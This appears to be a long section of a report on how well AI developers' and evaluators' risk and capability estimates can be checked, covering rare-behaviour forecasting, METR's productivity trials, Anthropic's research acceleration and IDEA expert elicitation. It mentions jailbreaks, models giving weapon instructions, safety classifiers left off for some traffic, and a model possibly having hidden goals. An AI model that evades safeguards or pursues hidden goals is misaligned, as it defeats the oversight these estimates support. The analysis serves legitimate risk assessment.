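Developers can check estimates for moderately rare events much sooner than estimates for catastrophes. Suppose a team gives each of 30 independent failures a 1% chance, but the true chance is 10%. The chance that at least one happens is then about 96%, compared with 26% if the team is right. If two or three happen, the most likely numbers at a 10% rate, the developer has good reason to doubt the team's estimates.

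Lorenz and Fritz used test scores in this way to grade panels made up of five copies of a language model, each playing a different expert. They hid one AI agent's result on a set of cybersecurity tasks and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' results. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error on three sets of tasks was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

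When the researchers withheld the names of the agents and tasks, the models' predictions became little better than noise. The models had evidently been using relevant knowledge, as the test of responding to evidence requires. The ranges they predicted were much worse than their central estimates, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the tasks. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as confidence intervals.

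On one set of tasks, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A developer faces the same situation whenever it assesses a model more capable than any before it. Accurate predictions of mid-range scores are therefore weak evidence that predictions for the next frontier model will be accurate, and developers should grade the two kinds of prediction separately.

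Scores on near-term questions indicate how reliable estimates of catastrophic risk are only if the same people make both kinds of estimate in the same way, because a careful monthly forecast is no evidence about a hurried answer on launch day. Someone must also choose the questions before the answers are known and include hard ones, since Moore and Healy's quizzes suggest that people can be underconfident on easy questions.

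The near-term events used to test a team's forecasts must also share causes with the catastrophe. Jailbreaks do, because misuse may depend on them, so a team that repeatedly underestimates jailbreaks has probably underestimated the risk of misuse too. A poor forecasting record is more informative than a good one, because a team could predict every jailbreak well and still be wrong about whether a model has hidden goals. People who are accurate about 10% chances may also be unable to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

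### Extrapolating from test queries

A model may give dangerous instructions only once in a million answers. A test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly miss it, but the failure would still occur in a service with millions of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a method for predicting such failures before they appear.

In one forecasting method, developers first estimate the probability that the model's answer to each test query shows the unwanted behaviour, for example by asking the same query many times. A single pass or fail result can miss this risk, because a query that the model refused once may still produce the behaviour one time in 10,000. Developers then take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to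 predict the probability for the worst query in a much larger set.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the method's assumption it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. It would be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

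Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce a specific harmful answer, which takes less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer.

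The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the test queries. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. In a smaller test that counted answers containing a key term for the substance, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

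Developers can use the same data to estimate the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment, which may be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also estimates the risk of each query and uses the estimates to forecast the worst case among new queries. It used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to forecast the other 70%. The set consisted of 309 queries in 25 wordings each, so the forecast covered new queries from the same pool but not new kinds of attack.

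The forecasts apply to real use only if the test queries resemble what users will send. Jones and colleagues assumed this and did not test what happens when it is false. Attackers adapt, and a single jailbreak shared online could make the worst query far worse than the trend predicts. Developers can reduce this problem by taking test queries from recent use and repeating the forecast as new queries arrive, but they cannot sample attacks that nobody has invented yet.

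The trend must also continue far beyond the test data. Jones and colleagues checked it for deployments up to a thousand times as large as the test. A developer that tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion is extrapolating to a deployment a million times as large, and the further it extrapolates, the more an error in the slope distorts the forecast.

Finally, the measured behaviour must be the one that leads to harm. The method can estimate how often a model will give out dangerous instructions, but not how often someone will follow them successfully. The developer still needs judges to estimate that, and can grade them only on the parts of the question that have known answers.

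## How accurate developers' and evaluators' estimates have been

Few judgements about AI risk have been tested against outcomes. Most of those tested concern what models can do or how much they speed up work. METR did most of the testing, first through its own trials and then during eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data in 2026.

### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. Most who used AI worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's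 Claude models.

After the study, METR asked the programmers for another estimate. It also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and asked them to predict the result. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The last column of the table is the actual time with AI divided by the predicted time with AI, for tasks that would take the same time without it.

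| Who estimated | Predicted effect of AI on time | Actual time ÷ predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, before the tasks | 24% less | 1.57 |
| Programmers, after the study | 20% less | 1.49 |
| Machine-learning specialists | 38% less | 1.92 |
| Economists | 39% less | 1.95 |

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so even its most favourable end contradicts every group's average prediction.

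The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 is perfect. But they still got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Programmers find out how long a task took, but never how long it would have taken if they had made the opposite choice about using AI. Experience therefore corrects their forecasts of task length but not their estimates of AI's effect. Staff who estimate how much a model speeds up their research have the same problem.

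Screen recordings suggest why the programmers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and checking the output. Some said working with AI took less effort, so they may have thought they were working faster. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising, because these programmers knew their projects unusually well and AI might have greatly sped up people starting a new project.

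METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the newcomers. The 18% is close to the 20% reduction that the original group had wrongly reported a year earlier. But the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

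METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, so the best method of checking these estimates is becoming less reliable while the estimates become more important.

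In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but creating 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR expected a gap, because people take on extra tasks of little value once AI makes them quick. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

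### Software engineers' ranges

Software engineers often estimate how much effort a job will take and then find out, so their ranges can also be checked against results. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken study these ranges in *Better Sure than Safe?*. For example, a manager might be 90% confident that a project will need between two stated amounts of work.

In a separate experiment, Jørgensen and Teigen asked 12 software professionals to give 90% ranges for the effort spent on 30 maintenance tasks that other people had finished. They told the professionals the actual effort after each answer. The ranges contained it 64% of the time on the first ten tasks, 70% on the next ten and 81% on the last ten. Even after twenty rounds of feedback, the ranges missed almost twice as often as they should have. Connolly and Dean found a larger error among people estimating programming tasks, whose 98% ranges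 contained the actual effort only 60% of the time. Training raised that to about 70%.

These people were estimating familiar work, and in the first experiment they could consult records of similar projects. Staff at an AI developer who estimate what a new model will do have less information and get feedback less often. If they answered one question per release and the company released six models a year, thirty rounds of feedback would take five years.

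### Forecasts of what models would be able to do

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make and grade predictions, ran a tournament in 2022 for AI specialists and superforecasters. It later compared some of their forecasts with results from 2025. Three were about the best AI scores on sets of test questions, and one was about whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

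| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The superforecasters gave the four results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. A single cause, unexpectedly fast progress, could explain all four misses, so they are weaker evidence than four separate errors would be. They are still relevant to whom a developer should ask, because the superforecasters, who earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions, did worse on these AI questions than people who worked in the field. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that skill in forecasting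 familiar events carries over to AI.

Trend lines have also given estimates that were too low. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, by how long those tasks take skilled people. It previously estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's update for 2026, growth had reached about tenfold a year. Starting from a one-hour horizon, the old trend gives 3.3 hours after a year and the new pace gives ten, so a forecast from the old trend would be too low by a factor of about three.

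Forecasters can test a trend line by fitting it to older results and checking it against newer ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of capability, comparing straight lines with curves that steepen. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, so it will soon be possible to check that forecast.

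### The speed of Anthropic's progress

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the project's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

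METR wrote that a marked acceleration would have been surprising in advance. Research tends to have diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power, so other inputs would have had to grow very fast. Zvi collected several earlier estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's team, before the assessment | No substantial acceleration |
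| Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, forecast for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR, November 2026 | 1.9 times on the index, about 2 overall |

Part of the rise in the last three rows comes from a change in which models the data include. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that, according to METR, its figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included new, unreleased models. Outsiders who based their forecasts on public models could not have seen these.

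Greenblatt's forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 compared with METR's central figure, which is itself an estimate. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the result falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. METR thought this might be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Greenblatt's forecast was therefore probably too low, though his upper figure of 1.3 could still prove right.

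Some people had guessed higher. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He based this on Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the code was of equal quality. Colleagues at METR disagreed. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up of research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI at 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

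A faster engineer does not speed up the whole company by the same amount, so these two figures need converting before they can be compared with METR's. Under Redwood Research's formula, which raises labour speed to the power of 0.55 and attributes two thirds of progress to research, a 1.6-fold labour speed-up makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. That matches what Greenblatt expected for 2026 but is well below what METR found.

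The same formula gives a rough check on Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed. In informal polls on Slack, they estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times faster in October. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI raised the overall pace from 1 to about 1.7. To produce that rise, research staff would have to work about 3.8 times faster, so the polls would overstate the gain threefold. With the lower exponent of 0.3, which Redwood Research also found plausible, they would have to work about 11.5 times faster, almost what they claimed. Judging the staff's accuracy would require a better understanding of how research labour turns into progress.

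Other causes also make the 80% figure harder to interpret. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

### How the August report put it

In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but said the speedup was less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

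The figure of 1.97 was only 1.5% below Anthropic's early-warning threshold of 2, but Anthropic said publicly that it had not crossed the threshold, without conveying how close it was. Someone who read the private version might have put the chance that Anthropic had crossed it at 30% or 40%, while someone who read only the public sentence had no reason to go above a few per cent. METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, and Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, later interpreted the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

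Anthropic's reasoning from February had a larger gap. Its argument about automated research relied mainly on models being unable to replace an entry-level researcher, and in May METR (2026) objected that research might accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it. By October, Anthropic's staff were describing such an acceleration to METR, and said it came mainly from AI assisting people, with only early signs of fully autonomous work.

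Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the forecasts only against METR's conclusion and the part of its data that became public.

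### The revised chemical and biological rating

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", relying partly on the classifiers that turned out to have been off for its contractors' traffic for eleven months. According to rud.is, Anthropic retroactively raised the rating in its August report, though not above "low".

Anthropic corrected the rating after learning that its filters did not cover some traffic it had assumed they covered, not in response to an attack. The rating was off by one step on a scale of undefined words, so nobody can express the error as a numerical factor.

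A range around the February rating would not have revealed the problem. Suppose Anthropic had tested its classifiers on thousands of dangerous requests and reported that they stopped between 98.5% and 99.5%. More tests would have narrowed that range, but all of them would have measured the filters while they were switched on. If one dangerous request in a hundred came through a channel without filters, classifiers in the middle of the range would stop only about 98% of all dangerous requests, and the share getting through would roughly double, from 1% to 2%. A small gap like this matters more when the filters are better. With classifiers that stop only 90%, it would raise the number getting through by about 9%.

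The true effect was probably smaller than in this example, because few contractors are likely to want a weapon. Anthropic could have caught the omission by asking instead how likely it was that the filters were off somewhere, and by having someone check the logs before answering.

The February misalignment rating for Opus 4.6 had a similar weakness, because Anthropic had not yet found the January break-in recorded in its transcripts. In both cases the missing fact was in the company's own records, so questioning experts in biology or misalignment more carefully would not have uncovered it.

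### Which way the errors run

The capability forecasts that have been checked were too low. The tournament's forecasters underestimated all four of the 2025 results, and actual progress outpaced the old time-horizon trend within a year. People are more likely to write about surprises than about forecasts that came true, so the published cases may exaggerate how often forecasts are too low.

Estimates of speed have been both too high and too low, depending on the question. The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI was helping them, and the staff polled at Anthropic may have done the same. Forecasters of a whole company's progress mostly guessed too low. A developer therefore cannot correct its estimates with one rule, such as halving staff reports. Halving would have helped in early 2025, but it would have reduced the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card to 0.85, turning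 an acceleration into a slowdown.

METR's own staff may underestimate how much AI helps. In the spring survey, they reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leaned towards thinking their estimates were closer to the truth because they knew how badly people had misjudged AI's help in 2025, but it also listed the possibility that they gave that finding too much weight. The team did not expect an acceleration at Anthropic, which fits the second explanation but does not prove it.

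The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 adds almost nothing to the record. Its lowest answer, under 50%, would have survived nearly any outcome.

There is almost no record of how accurate estimates of harm have been. Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings between February and August, both times after discoveries about safeguards or test incidents. Neither change followed a catastrophe that could have shown whether "very low" or "low" was closer to the truth. Two upward revisions at one company are too few to show a bias, and a company that looks hard for its own mistakes will mostly find ones that raise its estimates.

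Errors in forecasting capability can still indicate how uncertain an estimate of harm should be. Suppose a team estimates the probability of an attack by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, and one step depends on what models will be able to do in a year. If the probability for that step is off by a factor of three, as the old trend was for time horizons, the final estimate will be off by the same factor even if the other probabilities are right. A range for harm that spans less than that needs a good explanation.

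### Records that would allow a verdict

Developers and evaluators would need to record their forecasts so that others can grade them. Each entry would give the exact question, the date, the forecaster's probability or range, the models and data they had seen, and the source that would settle the question. The record should keep each forecaster's first answer even if they change it after a discussion.

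The entry also has to specify in advance how the outcome will be measured. METR's estimate of acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, so people who had forecast 1.3 and 2.5 could each pick a method that made them right. A usable question would include the version of the index, the models in the calculation and the baseline period. For example, the question could be how fast Anthropic's scores will rise between October 2026 and October 2027 compared with the year before.

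Such records could show fairly quickly whether ranges are too narrow. Suppose a developer's staff gave twenty 90% ranges for a new model's results. If they were as overconfident as the software professionals were on their first ten tasks, there would be about a 78% chance that fourteen or fewer ranges contained the actual result, compared with about 1% for calibrated staff.

METR plans to survey the same people again. They expected AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, and METR can compare that forecast with what they report then. This would show whether they can predict their own later impressions, but those impressions may be wrong in the same way as the earlier ones. A developer could estimate AI's effect on speed more accurately by randomly choosing some tasks for staff to do without AI, and paying them enough to agree.

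To check its estimates of harm, a developer needs a separate list of the claims each rating depends on, such as "the classifiers run on all outside traffic". For each claim, it would record how sure it is, who last checked and when. If it lists 40 claims and is 99% sure of each, an audit should find fewer than one false on average. If the claims are independent, the chance of finding three or more false is below 1%, so that result would show that the developer trusts its own systems too much.

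Evaluators should keep the same kind of record, because regulators and the public rely on their judgements too. METR wrote in November that it had seen no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though its view had changed several times and it was not confident. If it now states what slowdown would count against that view, and how likely it thinks such a slowdown is, anyone can grade the forecast in late 2027.

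## Whether structured methods of asking give better estimates

A developer can try to get better forecasts from its staff by changing how it asks for them, as well as by grading them afterwards. Risk analysts have developed set procedures for asking, and researchers have begun to use them on AI because the same people can give very different answers to what looks like the same question.

### How the question changes the answer

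The Forecasting Research Institute found an extreme example of how the way a question is asked can change the answer when it surveyed the public alongside its 2022 tournament. It asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

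People who answer in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest sensible answer and so use "5%" to mean "unlikely". The examples may also have pulled answers towards the odds of a lightning strike, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its result cannot separate the two effects. It also does not show which median was closer to what people believed.

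In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post about the tournament, an employee expected the format to have a smaller effect on superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, and added that low-probability forecasting is "very little studied". Even a small fraction of the effect would matter for a release decision. If the format lowered an estimate tenfold, from 0.3% to 0.03%, a model above a 0.2% threshold would fall below it.

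Answer options can have the same effect as examples. METR proposed an option below 1% for Anthropic's staff survey, and including it would suggest to staff that such an answer is reasonable. A developer can measure the effect by giving half its staff a list of options and the other half an empty box. If the two groups' medians differ by a factor of ten, the developer should not rely on either.

Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2022 survey, one group of machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. A different group, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's failure to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is a case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Part of the gap may come from people answering in round numbers, since the median lay near the divide between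 those who answered 5% and those who answered 10%.

A question the institute asked its panel of AI experts has caused a dispute about what it measures. The institute described several scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would then choose each one as the best match. Each answer gives the share a panellist expects, which can differ from the probability they assign to the scenario. For example, one panellist may be certain that 30% of colleagues will choose the fastest scenario, while another sees a 30% chance that everyone will and otherwise expects no one to. Both answer 30%, although the first is sure that most of the panel will reject that scenario.

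Splitting a question into steps can also change the answer. Suppose a judge is reluctant to write any number below 5%. If the developer asks directly for the probability of an attack, the judge answers 5%. If it asks about three steps and the judge answers 5% each time, the product is 0.0125%, 400 times lower. Listing several routes to harm and adding their probabilities can raise the estimate instead, because the judge may give each route 5%. In a 17-month experiment on potential risks from advanced AI, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a way of generating questions called "conditional trees". Whatever questions a developer chooses, it can also ask for the total probability directly and have the judge explain any difference between the two estimates.

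### The IDEA procedure

The best-known structured method is Delphi, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer privately and give reasons, a facilitator sends round an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) is a more recent version. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain how to run it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

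In the first step, each expert investigates the questions alone. For a quantity, such as how many of 1,000 jailbreak attempts will succeed next month, the expert answers four questions in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

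The guide recommends asking experts for their lowest and highest estimates first, so that they consider unusual outcomes before settling on a best guess. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage uselessly wide ranges such as 0 to 1,000. An expert who is less than 50% confident in a range implies that the truth probably lies outside it, which experts rarely believe.

IDEA leaves out the fourth question when experts estimate the probability of a single event, such as a catastrophe. The question would require them to give a second probability, that their first was right, and many people find this confusing.

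In the second step, the experts see each other's answers without names and discuss them with a facilitator. They compare evidence and check whether they understood the question in the same way, without trying to reach agreement. Each expert then privately gives a final estimate, and the organisers combine the estimates mathematically. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background data until the discussion, because experts may anchor on it.

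Before the discussion, the facilitator converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence, usually 80%. Suppose an expert expects 10 to 100 successful jailbreaks, with a best guess of 40 and 60% confidence. The facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of 0 to 120. The expert never said zero was plausible, so they should correct the range in the second round. Stretching the range on a logarithmic scale would give about 6 to 136, which makes more sense for small rates.

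IDEA does not define "best guess", so experts may give the most likely value instead of the mean, which the expected-loss rule requires. Haran's doctoral dissertation describes a format in which people give a probability for each of a set of intervals that together cover all possible values. A developer could calculate the mean from these probabilities. Haran found that this format also makes people's ranges less overconfident.

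How the organisers combine estimates matters most when experts disagree. IDEA's standard method averages the experts' lowest values, best guesses and highest values. If one expert's range for a risk is 0.01% to 0.03% and another's is 2% to 3%, the averaged range is about 1% to 1.5%, which neither expert considers plausible. Organisers can instead fit a curve to each expert's answers and mix the curves, so that half the weight stays near each opinion. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for researchers who run trials on rare diseases, describes the mixture as harder to carry out but possibly more accurate. The mixture also shows officers deciding on a release that it would be very useful to find out which expert is right.

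### Tests of the procedure

The evidence for the four questions comes mainly from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010). In three studies, 79 experts predicted rates of infectious disease or the size of marine invertebrate populations. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident, but less so than in earlier research.

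A comparison with earlier research is weak evidence because the experts and topics differed. Two of the studies directly compared the four-question method with a three-question version that fixed the confidence level in advance. The four-question method reduced overconfidence by about 0.6 standard deviations more, but the 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the advantage could be close to zero.

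Part of any benefit probably comes from letting people choose their own confidence level. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, cite earlier work in which people were less overconfident when they could choose the level themselves. They also cite an experiment by Budescu and Du in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide. A developer could therefore ask for 70% ranges, but it would then have to guess at the values outside them.

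The order of the questions seems to matter less than the guide suggests. Mandel and colleagues asked 550 members of the public for percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Some gave a best guess first and others gave a range first. Giving the range first reduced the average error by 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points in each of three experiments, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of nine tests. The order did not affect how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

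Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the whole procedure in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. Seventy-six people in eight groups answered questions about the coming months on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of starfish that divers would count at one reef. Fifty-eight completed both rounds. The researchers could check the answers to 13 of the 14 questions against later data.

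After the discussion, the typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time, up from 69%. That is close to the ideal 80%, but the improvement amounts to one more question out of 13, which could easily be chance. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall, but when a group's average best guess changed, it improved only about half the time. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, so people may have improved just from looking at the questions again.

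The discussion helped catch mistakes. One participant had written 60 starfish but meant 0.6, and corrected it after seeing the other answers. The true figure was 0.14. Two questions also turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies that collected the data had checked the wording.

Hemming and colleagues found that neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Combining all 58 people's answers was no more accurate than combining those of an average group of five to nine. A developer can therefore run a useful panel with fewer than ten people but should invite a few extra, since nearly a quarter of the participants dropped out.

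IDEA has also helped groups predict which research findings will replicate, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies. Other formats may be better still at reducing overconfidence. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computerised tool that works out a range from a person's repeated choices. In four experiments, the tool's ranges were much less overconfident than those from eight methods that asked for values directly.

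Discussion is less likely to help when experts disagree about how the world works. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, specialists and superforecasters debated existential risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much. An afternoon panel on misaligned AI can clear up misunderstandings, but it probably will not settle that kind of disagreement.

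### Turning test scores into probabilities

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA to have experts estimate the chance of success at one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, criminals use targeted emails to get into the systems of a large American company, and must then make and install malware. Forecasters in another study had estimated a 25% chance of success at this step for criminals without AI.

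The researchers chose five of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, which lists the fastest human team's time for each puzzle. For the chosen five, those times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. The experts had to assume that a given puzzle was the hardest one a model could solve, and estimate the criminals' chance of success with that model's help.

The researchers invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. The researchers later removed answers from two people who had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two groups. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. The table shows each group's average answer after discussion for the first four puzzles.

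| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A thought many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model able to solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought real malware development involves many connected problems, so a model that solves isolated puzzles would help little. A release decision depends on the increase over the 25% baseline. For the 244-minute puzzle, that increase is 33 percentage points in group A and 8 in group B, a difference of about four times, although group A's estimate is less than twice group B's.

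Discussion brought the estimates within a group closer together. On the 244-minute puzzle, group A's first answers ran from 40% to 60%, and its final answers from 55% to 60%. If all the experts had been in one group, they might have settled on a single figure, and the researchers would not have learned how much the estimates depended on whether puzzles resemble real attacks. A developer should therefore run at least two separate groups on any important question.

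Discussion also corrected what looks like a misreading. One expert gave 75% for the easiest puzzle and lowered it to 30% after seeing the other answers.

The pilot had other weaknesses. The experts saw the puzzles from easiest to hardest, and some felt pressure to raise their estimate each time. All of them started from the 25% baseline, which probably anchored them. The experts also asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Experts who agree about everything else can give different estimates if they make different assumptions about these details.

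The researchers concluded that adding more puzzles would not resolve the disagreement. They recommended trials that measure how much a model helps people with realistic tasks. Such trials would replace part of the experts' judgement with data.

### Preparing the estimates before the model exists

Murray and colleagues extended the approach in December 2025. Their method divides an attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage done. Experts estimate each of these for attacks made without AI, then estimate how each would change if a model reached certain levels on a test. The developer of a new model tests it and looks up the estimates for the level it reached.

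A panel can therefore work on the estimates before the model exists. This moves the slowest part of the process out of the weeks before launch, and outsiders can take part without access to an unreleased model.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the companion paper, shows how much work this requires. It describes a panel of nine cybersecurity experts whom the researchers chose for convenience. One scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, had ten quantities and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate required four numbers, 200 in total, plus written reasons. The IDEA guide recommends no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, so this one scenario would take about three days.

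Prepared estimates go out of date as defenders improve and criminals change their methods. A 2025 figure for "attempts per year" may be wrong by 2027. The method also gives the same estimate for every model that can solve the hardest task on the test, so a developer would have to extrapolate when the risk was highest.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on harm from AI to check their estimates properly. The European Union's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what qualifies.

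The approach also works better for estimating the risk of misuse than of misalignment. Cybersecurity experts can imagine what a criminal would do with a model that solves a given puzzle, but a panel has no comparable test result for estimating how likely a model is to pursue a hidden goal.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

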